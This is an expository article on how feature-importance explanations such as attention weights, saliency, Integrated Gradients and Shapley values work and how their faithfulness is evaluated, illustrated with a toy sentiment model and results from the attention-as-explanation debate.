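# Do attention, saliency and Shapley values agree? How feature-importance explanations are evaluated

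## What attention, saliency and Shapley values measure

Feature-importance explanations are machine learning methods for finding out how much each part of an input mattered to a model's prediction. Each method takes one prediction and returns a list of scores, one for each input feature, such as a word in a film review or a pixel in a photograph. This list is usually called an *attribution*. People use attributions to look for errors in a model and to judge whether to trust it. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) describes a content moderator handling an appeal against the automatic removal of a post. An attribution could show the moderator which passage led the model to flag the post as misinformation.

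Attribution methods often rank the same words differently. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, began openly disputing these differences in 2019. Many had been using *attention weights* to judge which words were important. These weights are non-negative numbers, summing to one, with which a model averages its internal representations of the words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared them with two other attributions, found mostly weak correlations, and argued that standard attention weights do not explain predictions. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter contested their tests later that year. The dispute was about *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction. A very small model is enough to show first what each kind of score measures.

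Suppose a classifier rates how positive a film review is, and only three words affect it:

score = 0.5 + 0.1·fine + 0.3·must·see

Suppose a model gives an empty review a score of 0.5. It adds 0.1 if the review contains "fine" and 0.3 if it contains both "must" and "see". A review with all three words scores 0.9, and "fine" accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4 difference. The remaining 0.3 is harder to divide between "must" and "see". Deleting "must" from the full review lowers the score by 0.3, but adding it to an empty review changes nothing. Both results are true of the model, and we already know its whole formula, so inspecting it further couldn't settle which result is the word's real importance.

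### The attention classifier

Jain and Wallace's classifier represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector called an embedding. An encoder turns the sequence of embeddings into a sequence of vectors called hidden states, with one hidden state hₜ for each position t. Jain and Wallace mostly used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each hidden state contains information about other tokens as well as its own.

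The model then gives every hidden state a relevance score φ(hₜ, Q) by comparing it with a query vector Q. Q represents the question in question answering, and the second sentence in natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace tried an additive form of φ, vᵀtanh(W₁hₜ + W₂Q), with learned parameters v, W₁ and W₂, and a scaled dot product, hₜ·Q/√m, where m is the length of the vectors. For sentiment classification there may be no query, and the score then depends on hₜ alone.

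A softmax function turns the relevance scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights:

α = softmax(φ(h, Q))

The model uses the attention weights αₜ to average the hidden states hₜ into a single vector, h_α = Σₜ αₜhₜ. A final layer with parameters θ then turns that vector into the output, ŷ = σ(θ·h_α), where σ converts the result into probabilities.

In the last step, θ·h_α = Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ), so each position adds its attention weight times θ·hₜ to the result. A position with weight 0.5 adds nothing if θ·hₜ is zero, and it pushes the prediction down if θ·hₜ is negative, even though the weight itself is always positive. If a model with the toy model's behaviour had attention weights of 0.5 on "fine", 0.3 on "must" and 0.2 on "see", nobody could work out from those weights alone how deleting any of the words would change the score.

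Attention weights also apply to hidden states rather than to individual words. The BiLSTM's state at "see" may already contain information from "must", so a weight on that state is not a weight on "see" alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) had made a similar point in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, two years before the dispute. They noted that a token in a recurrent network with attention can also influence the output through the recurrent state and the memory cell, and that attention weights don't measure that influence.

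### Attention in a transformer

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have many sets of attention weights. In every layer, each token attends to all the tokens several times in parallel, once per *attention head*. For their main experiments in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a model with 6 layers and 8 heads, which has 48 attention matrices for one input. Many transformer classifiers make their prediction from a special classification token, so the natural choice for an explanation is that token's row of weights in the last layer. By then, however, every position holds a mixture of information from the whole sentence. In their examples, Abnar and Zuidema found the raw weights almost uniform above the third layer.

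Their remedy, *attention rollout*, traces the weights back to the input. It first averages the heads in each layer into one matrix W. It then allows for the residual connection, by which a layer adds its result to its own input instead of replacing it. In symbols, the values V in the next layer are V + WV = (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, and rescaling so that each row again sums to one gives

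A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

Rollout multiplies the matrices A of all the layers together, from the last down to the first. The classification token's row of the product contains one score per input token, and each score is a sum over paths. Suppose that, after the adjustment, the classification token in layer two puts 0.4 on the position of "see", and that this position in layer one puts 0.3 on "must". The path from "must" through "see" then carries 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and rollout adds this to the products along every other path from "must". Abnar and Zuidema's companion method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities.

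Rollout tracks information across layers by assuming that attention weights are the proportions in which information moves. Abnar and Zuidema warn about their simplifying assumptions, and *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats the scores as a description of propagation through attention, not of the exact evolution of the hidden states. Rollout is also limited in explaining a particular decision because it estimates each token's contribution to the classification token regardless of which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. The list of scores would therefore be the same whether it accompanied a "positive" or a "negative" verdict.

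### Deletions and gradients

The other attributions start from the output. *Leave-one-out* is the simplest of them: remove one feature, keep the rest, and record the change.

leave-one-out score of i = f(x) − f(x without i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) developed this idea for language models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erasing words, phrases, hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors. In the toy model, the scores for "fine", "must" and "see" are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. They sum to 0.7, although the full review scores only 0.4 more than the empty one, because the 0.3 for the phrase "must see" counts once for each word. Jain and Wallace measured the change as the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two output distributions. This distance has no sign, so a word that supports the prediction and one that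 opposes it can get equal scores.

*Saliency* methods replace the deletion with calculus. The basic score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly:

gradient score of i = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used gradients to draw a saliency map of an image for a chosen class. *Input × gradient* multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, xᵢ·∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, much as one would multiply a coefficient by its feature's value in a linear model. If the toy formula also holds for fractional values, the gradient and input × gradient scores at the full review are both (0.1, 0.3, 0.3), the same as leave-one-out.

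A text model represents each token as a vector with hundreds of entries, so the gradient gives hundreds of values per token instead of a single score. Jain and Wallace got a single score by taking the gradient with respect to the 1 in the word's one-hot vector, then taking its absolute value. By the chain rule, this gradient equals the word's embedding multiplied entry by entry by the embedding's gradient and summed, which is why Neely and colleagues list the method as input × gradient. Jain and Wallace also held the attention weights fixed while differentiating, so their score leaves out any effect a word has by changing those weights.

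Gradients and single deletions can both miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output depends on the sum of two inputs only until that sum reaches 1. With both inputs at 1, removing either changes nothing and the slope is zero for both, so both methods give each input a score of zero. The scores add up to zero because either input can stand in for the other, whereas the scores for "must" and "see" added up to too much because each word was indispensable.

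### Baselines

To get past a flat region, one has to compare the input with something further away, called the *baseline*. This is a neutral input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition and an all-zero embedding for text. They concede that the zero embedding is not a valid input to a text model, but defend it by arguing that unimportant words tend to acquire small embeddings in training. Neely and colleagues use the padding token, a filler that makes texts equally long. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and point out that input × gradient implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

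*Integrated Gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

Integrated Gradients score of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + s(x − b))/∂xᵢ ds

In practice, one adds up the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line. Starting from an empty review, the values of all three toy words rise together from 0 to 1. When each value is s, the slope for "must" is 0.3·s, because "see" is also at s. That slope averages 0.15 along the line. The result for the three words is (0.1, 0.15, 0.15), which sums to exactly 0.4, the difference in output between the empty and full reviews. The sum matches this difference in general, because the small changes in output along a path add up to the difference between its ends.

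Changing the baseline changes the attribution even when the model and input stay the same. If the baseline already contains "must", the factor xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for that word and "see" receives the whole 0.3, so the scores are (0.1, 0, 0.3), which still total 0.4. They now explain why the model rates this review higher than one that says only "must".

*DeepLIFT*, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also divides the difference from a baseline (they call it the reference) but works backwards through the network in one pass. It gives each input a contribution Cᵢ such that

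Σᵢ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the slope of a unit, which gradients use, with the unit's change in output divided by its change in input. For words fully present or absent, a network can compute must·see as ReLU(must + see − 1), where the ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. From the empty review to the full one, the unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 0.5. Each word raises the input by 1, so each gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, as with Integrated Gradients.

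DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients can give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two networks, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), that have the same output for every input. At x = (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues count the Rescale rule's inconsistency against DeepLIFT. Their criticism seems right if the aim is to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less clearly so if the aim is to describe how the network computed the output.

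### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Features take the part of players, and a *payoff function* v gives every subset of features a value, with zero for the empty set. As Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, set it out, one adds the features in some order, notes how much the payoff changes when feature i arrives, and averages over all n! orders of the n features:

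Shapley value of i = (1/n!) · Σ over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

Here P is the set of features that come before i. For the toy model, let v be the score minus 0.5, with missing words set to zero. The three words can be added in six orders. Adding "must" raises v by 0.3 in the three orders where "see" comes before it, and leaves v unchanged in the other three. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.15, and the values for all three words are (0.1, 0.15, 0.15). Leave-one-out measures the effect of each word when it comes last, while adding each word alone to an empty review measures its effect when it comes first, which gives (0.1, 0, 0).

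Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same result here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Along the straight line from the baseline to that point, x₁ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5), because the minimum stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. They call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". To support using the straight line, they offered a proof that it alone satisfies certain conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and give sets of conditions under which uniqueness holds.

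*LIME*, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, takes a statistical route. It creates many altered copies of the input, with random sets of words deleted, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g to the results. In the usual linear form g(z) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if the copy z retains word i and 0 if not. The weights wᵢ are the attribution, and LIME chooses them to minimise

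Σ over copies z of π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The function π gives more influence to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complexity. With no penalty and equal influence for all eight possible versions of the toy review, the fit is (0.1, 0.15, 0.15) with a constant of 0.425, which adds up to 0.825 for the full review, not the true 0.9. If nearly all the influence goes to the original and its three one-word deletions, the scores become (0.1, 0.3, 0.3). The first scores match the Shapley values and the second match the leave-one-out scores, so the method can produce either result depending on the neighbourhood the user chooses.

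Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several of these methods together under the name *SHAP*. They observed that LIME, DeepLIFT and earlier Shapley methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. They proposed Shapley values in which the payoff for a subset S of features is the expected prediction when only those features are known.

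v(S) = E[f(z) | features in S have their actual values]

Suppose the model ignores a fourth word that always accompanies "fine" in the data and is unrelated to the other words. Knowing the ignored word reveals that "fine" is there, so under this payoff the two share the credit equally. Filling in missing words independently of the ones present would instead give the ignored word no credit. Lundberg and Lee's practical approximations often assume such independence, so software called SHAP may compute either quantity.

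Cost forces approximation in any case. A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets. One can sample random orders, or use one of three common shortcuts. Kernel SHAP keeps LIME's regression, drops the penalty, requires an exact match for the full and the empty input, and gives a copy that keeps k of the n features the influence

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k)·k·(n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. Lundberg and Lee proved that the solution over all subsets is then exactly the Shapley value; in practice one fits it to a sample. Deep SHAP adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass, with average feature values as the reference. Grad-SHAP averages calculations of the Integrated Gradients kind over many baselines from the data.

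The toy results, side by side:

| Calculation | fine | must | see | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out; gradient at the full review | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value; Integrated Gradients from an empty review | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients from a review containing "must" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Each word added alone to an empty review | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Attention weights (assumed) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |

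None of these rows contains a mistake. An editor who wants to know which word can be cut without lowering the review's rating needs leave-one-out. Someone who wants to divide the full 0.4 among the words needs scores that add up to it, and must first choose a baseline to compare the review with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through a similar product of two features under the heading "Disagreement Without Error". In their view, a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a payoff function, a baseline, a path and a way of perturbing the input. A low correlation between two attributions, such as attention weights and gradients, is therefore not enough to show that either is wrong.

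## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

When two attributions disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust, so most researchers judge them by their faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

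Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation highlights the defendant's earlier convictions but the model relied mostly on a postcode, the judge would have no reason to object, because a sensible person would look at earlier convictions too. A strange explanation would at least have raised doubts. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

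Such explanations are easy to produce, for example by training a second model on explanations written by people. They may sound right, but nothing ensures that they describe what the first model did.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the predictions.

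### Three assumptions behind the tests

Researchers have no independent record of a model's reasoning to check an explanation against, so they test for properties they expect a faithful explanation to have. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests, without endorsing the assumptions themselves.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If this is true, a method is unfaithful when it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. One can test a method by training a second model to copy the first one's predictions and then comparing the method's explanations of the two. The assumption also supports *fidelity*, a test for explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree that imitates a large network. The test measures how often the tree and the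 network agree. If an explanation can't make predictions, people can instead guess the model's output from the input and the explanation alone.

However, two models can reach the same outputs by different routes. One program could calculate the toy review score from its formula, while another looked it up in a table of the eight possible reviews. Attention has this problem even in the classifier's final step, where each position adds its attention weight αₜ times θ·hₜ to the result. Suppose two models read the same two-word text:

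| | Attention weights | Values of θ·hₜ | Added to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Model B | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 |

If the two models match like this on every input, attention is unfaithful under the model assumption, even though each set of weights correctly describes how its model averaged the hidden states. Sundararajan and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they criticize DeepLIFT for giving different attributions to two networks with identical outputs.

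The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method this way, researchers change the input slightly, check that the output has barely changed, and compare the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests are hard to run on text because words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts. They also consider the assumption more useful for refuting a method than for proving it faithful, since one counterexample is enough to refute it, but a proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs.

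An explanation can be correct and still fail a test that requires similar inputs to have similar explanations. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) equals 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), which are almost identical. The smaller value is x₁ at the first point and x₂ at the second, so the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). At both points, the gradient correctly identifies the variable that limits the output.

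The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they treat heat maps as explanations. It also supports erasure tests, in which researchers delete the highest-scoring tokens and expect the prediction to change, or delete the lowest-scoring ones and expect it to stay the same.

"Must" and "see" in the toy model break the assumption, since neither has any effect without the other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a higher-stakes example. American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose an applicant's short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to their risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past delinquency adds 3 and recent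 credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley value splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor would. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

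### Consistency and exclusivity

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, identified two premises in the case against attention. The *consistency requirement* is that a faithful attribution must agree with other measures of importance. The *exclusivity requirement* is that an explanation fails if a very different one fits the same prediction equally well. Jain and Wallace had said that attention weights should meet both requirements if they are faithful explanations.

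The consistency requirement doesn't follow from any of the three assumptions. Drawing on Neely and colleagues, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) explains that a test of agreement presupposes that one of the methods is nearly ideal. But Jain and Wallace said that gradients need not be the "ground truth", and that how strong a correlation ought to be is subjective. They defended their comparison on the grounds that attention agreed poorly with both gradients and leave-one-out, which generally agreed better with each other.

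The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out is some evidence, but weaker than it seems, because the two methods are not independent. Both start from the full input and change one word at a time, and in the toy model they give exactly the same scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless found this part of the argument convincing and criticized the other requirement instead.

To test exclusivity, Jain and Wallace replaced a model's attention weights with very different ones and often got nearly the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg interpreted this as a use of the prediction assumption, since the decisions were similar but the explanations differed. The test fits that assumption only loosely, because Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly and left the input alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model's attention weights are computed by a component trained together with the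 rest of the model, so weights that no trained model has produced are not an equally good explanation. They instead trained new models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently, an approach that Jacovi and Goldberg place mainly under the model assumption. Part of the dispute was therefore about whether a rival explanation consists of different weights inside the same model or a different model that produces them.

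Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected exclusivity on principle. They regard attention as one explanation of a prediction, not the only one. Jain and Wallace had already accepted that a prediction might have several plausible explanations, but thought that a model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right when either of two words would have been enough for the prediction, because naming only one is then incomplete but not false. Their point is a weaker defense of using a heat map to argue that the unmarked words didn't matter.

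### Rules for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg drew up guidelines to keep plausibility out of tests of faithfulness. Researchers should say which of the two properties they are testing. They shouldn't ask people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to answer wouldn't need the explanation. They also shouldn't compare the explanation with gold labels, which are human annotations of the right answer or of the words that support it. An explanation of a mistaken prediction should reveal the mistake, even if no human annotator would have marked the same words.

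Jacovi and Goldberg also do not count "inherent" interpretability, which some researchers had attributed to attention, as evidence that an explanation is faithful. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they examine models that seem transparent by design. A selector picks some words from the text and passes only those to a predictor, so a user knows exactly what the predictor received. But the selector processes the whole text, and it could determine an answer itself and encode it in the pattern of words it picks.

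To see whether this was possible, they trained another classifier to guess a model's decision from the positions of the selected words alone. For one such design, on film reviews, the classifier scored 69, where random guessing would score 50. They note that this shows only that the design doesn't prevent the predictor from using the pattern, not that the predictor does use it.

A selector can also hide the reason for a decision without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about Iran interesting but says the writer was disappointed that it was so short. The selector might lean towards "negative" because of the word "Iran" but pass on only "disappointed", which leads the predictor to the same answer. This highlight is faithful by the usual definition, since the predictor received no other words. They conclude that the usual definition is "vague and incomplete".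 They propose that an explanation should accurately describe the causes of a decision, and that the model should also work the way users will infer from the explanation. They don't think requiring plausibility would help, because a user wants to understand the decision, not be persuaded of it.

### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers had mostly used these tests to show that one method after another was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue indefinitely. They argue that an explanation loses information by simplifying the model's reasoning, so it will depart from that reasoning on some inputs. A yes-or-no standard that every method fails is no help in choosing between them, so they call for degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input and not others.

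The argument from lost information goes a little too far, because an explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong. "Deleting 'fine' from the full review lowers its score by 0.1" describes very little of the toy model's behaviour, but it is exactly true. Problems arise when people draw broader conclusions from a heat map. Degrees of faithfulness are useful for judging those conclusions, but they need a scale, and Jacovi and Goldberg left its design to others.

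Reasonable measures of faithfulness can conflict. Suppose one explanation of the toy review, which scores 0.9, marks only "must", and another marks only "fine". Deleting "must" lowers the score by 0.3 and deleting "fine" lowers it by 0.1, so the first explanation looks better. But keeping only "must" lowers the score by 0.4 and keeping only "fine" lowers it by 0.3, so by this measure the second looks better. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures of faithfulness, including versions of these two, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

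Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement between methods to ambiguity about what an explanation claims, not to measurement error. Marking a word could mean that the prediction depends on it, or that the word is enough to support the prediction, and requiring explanations to be accurate doesn't settle which. They think the intended use should decide. For example, a lender's notice has to explain why an application failed, so they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, not with an ideal borrower. Their approach leaves some choices open, including how a notice should treat factors that matter only in combination.

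### Which definition of explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that whether attention is explanation depends on how explanation is defined. Some researchers they cite use the word for a plausible account of a decision, which need not match the process behind it. By this definition, finding a second set of attention weights doesn't discredit the first, and the proper test is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace didn't do. A stricter definition requires that a person be able to understand how the model connects inputs to outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the exclusivity requirement makes sense under this stricter definition. They agree that studying a model's attention doesn't reveal the connection if the model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they caution against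 a one-size-fits-all stance and encourage researchers to test attention in each setting.

Jain and Wallace can fairly reply that they had defined faithful explanation as showing why a model made its prediction, and that they tested attention weights against that definition. Arguing that attention is plausible doesn't refute their conclusion, and it wouldn't reassure the defendant in the recidivism case. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point is stronger under the stricter definition, because even people who agree to look for faithfulness still have to say what an attribution should be accurate about.

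One argument against attention also rests on a definition. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, report an argument by Grimsley and colleagues that attention can't be a causal explanation. The argument is that a causal explanation requires being able to change the attention while everything else stays fixed, which Grimsley and colleagues consider impossible in a deep neural network. In Jain and Wallace's classifier, however, one can overwrite the attention weights without changing any hidden state. Wiegreffe and Pinter asked whether the result still tells us about the original model.

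### Attention as one step in the computation

To define faithfulness, Bastings and Filippova asked who wants the explanation and why. They found that much of the literature implied the user was a model developer who wanted to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction. They see no good argument for using attention for that user and purpose. Saliency methods, which in their usage include deletion methods such as leave-one-out, typically account for the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe only one step of that computation, and the encoder may already have mixed information from different words before that step.

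They don't accept convenience as a defence of attention, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They also wonder why anyone would judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Attention matters much more to performance in machine translation than in text classification, but they note that even in translation, Ding and colleagues got better word alignments from saliency than from attention.

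However, a method can cover the whole computation and still mislead. In Shrikumar and colleagues' two-input network, the gradient passes through every step but gives both inputs a score of zero. Chaszczewicz describes tests on image models in which only two of the saliency methods fully passed. The others produced much the same image whether the model had been trained properly or on random labels, though this may partly reflect the particular networks and tasks. Jain and Wallace's gradient scores don't cover the whole computation, because they hold the attention weights fixed.

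Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable and that giving each word a score explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense. They don't endorse a specific method, and their argument is stronger against attention than for any one replacement. It also applies only to the developer's question. They mention a study by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster than unsupervised attention did. Someone who wants to know what a particular attention head does in a transformer has to look at its weights, because a saliency score for each input word would combine that head's effect with the effects of everything else in the network.

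## Correlation studies: how far the methods agree

Jain and Wallace opened their case against attention by measuring how similarly attention and other methods rank the words of a text. To calculate their measure, Kendall τ, one takes every pair of tokens and checks whether both methods rank the same one higher:

τ = (pairs ranked alike − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. Suppose one method ranks the tokens in "This film was painfully dull" as *dull, painfully, film, was, this* and another ranks them as *dull, painfully, this, was, film*. Of the ten pairs of tokens, the methods disagree on the order of the three among "film", "was" and "this" and agree on the other seven, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

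Both methods pick out the two words that make the review negative, so most readers would say they agree well. In a longer text, this kind of agreement has less effect on τ. If two rankings of ten tokens share the top two and reverse the other eight, they disagree on 28 of 45 pairs, and τ is about −0.24. A complete reversal is extreme, but random order in the lower ranks also keeps τ low if the text is long enough. IMDB film reviews, one of Jain and Wallace's datasets, average 179 tokens. If two methods agreed on the top ten words of a review that long, in order, and ranked the rest at random, their average τ would be about 0.11. In a long text, τ therefore depends mostly on low-ranked words, which people reading a heat map would ignore.

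One alternative is *top-k overlap*, the share of the k highest-scoring features that two methods have in common. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) call it feature agreement in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* and define five other measures. The table shows all six for the five-token example, with k = 5 and assuming that the two methods give "film" opposite signs.

| Measure | What it counts | What it ignores | Example |
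|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k found in both lists | Order and sign | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top k in exactly the same position | Near misses; sign | 0.6 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top k in both lists with the same sign | Order | 0.8 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share of the top k with the same position and sign | Near misses | 0.6 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's) | How far features move between the rankings | Whether they move near the top or the bottom | 0.6 |
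| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs ranked alike | Whether the pairs are near the top or the bottom | 0.7 |

The first four measures also ignore everything below the top k. For the last two, the user can choose which features to compare. None of the six uses the size of the scores, because the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed didn't think scores from different methods were comparable. Scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 therefore count as perfect agreement with scores of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32.

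The measures also have different chance levels. Unrelated rankings average 0 on Spearman's correlation but 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement, which equals (τ + 1)/2 when there are no ties, where τ is Kendall's correlation. For feature agreement on the top k of n features, the chance level is k/n. Two random choices of five features out of seven overlap by 71% on average and can't overlap by less than 60%. A feature agreement of 0.7 could therefore be strong for a long text but no better than chance for a table with few features.

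### Attention against gradients and deletions

Jain and Wallace measured τ on a wide range of English texts. Their classification tasks used short and long film reviews, tweets about drug side effects, newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, business and world news, and hospital discharge summaries. For question answering, they used CNN articles and three tasks from bAbI, a collection of very simple artificial stories, and for natural language inference, they used sentence pairs from SNLI. The average text length ranged from 8 tokens in the easiest bAbI task to nearly 2,200 in the discharge summaries about anemia.

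"Attention is not Explanation" compared the attention weights for each test text with a gradient score and with leave-one-out. The gradient score held the attention weights fixed to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while the model paid it the same attention as in the heat map. Leave-one-out, which reruns the model with one word removed, let the attention weights change and gave similar results.

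They ran the gradient comparison on BiLSTMs and on a much simpler "averaging" encoder, in which each hidden state depends only on the word at its own position. The table shows the mean τ for some datasets, with a range where the means differed between classes.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
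|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (short film reviews) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (question answering) | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 67 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
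| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Across all the datasets, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for BiLSTMs and from 0.48 to 0.84 for the averaging encoder. Between attention and leave-one-out, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. The BiLSTM range for gradients means that the two methods ranked about 54% to 74% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

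Many of these weak correlations were statistically significant. SST and IMDB had almost the same average correlation, but the correlation was significant in under 60% of SST texts and in practically every IMDB text. IMDB texts are longer and contain more pairs, which makes a weak correlation easier to distinguish from zero. A significant correlation shows that attention and gradients are related, but it doesn't show that one could replace the other.

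The pattern also held for medical records. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, trained models to predict outcomes such as death within a year, readmission to intensive care and complications after knee or hip surgery. The mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 for BiLSTMs and 0.55 to 0.89 for the simple encoder. Adding attention to the BiLSTM raised the area under the ROC curve by about 10 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect accuracy scores 100. The weak correlations therefore can't be explained by attention being useless to the model.

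### Noise or mixed-up words

One objection to τ is that it gives irrelevant words too much influence. If a review has 150 words that barely matter, the methods may order those words almost at random, which lowers τ even if they agree about the rest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness but gave two reasons to think it didn't explain their results.

Gradients and leave-one-out agreed much better with each other than with attention. The τ between them was on average more than 0.2 higher than the τ between attention and leave-one-out, and about 0.25 higher than the τ between attention and gradients. SNLI was the exception. The researchers argued that noise from irrelevant words should have lowered all these correlations equally.

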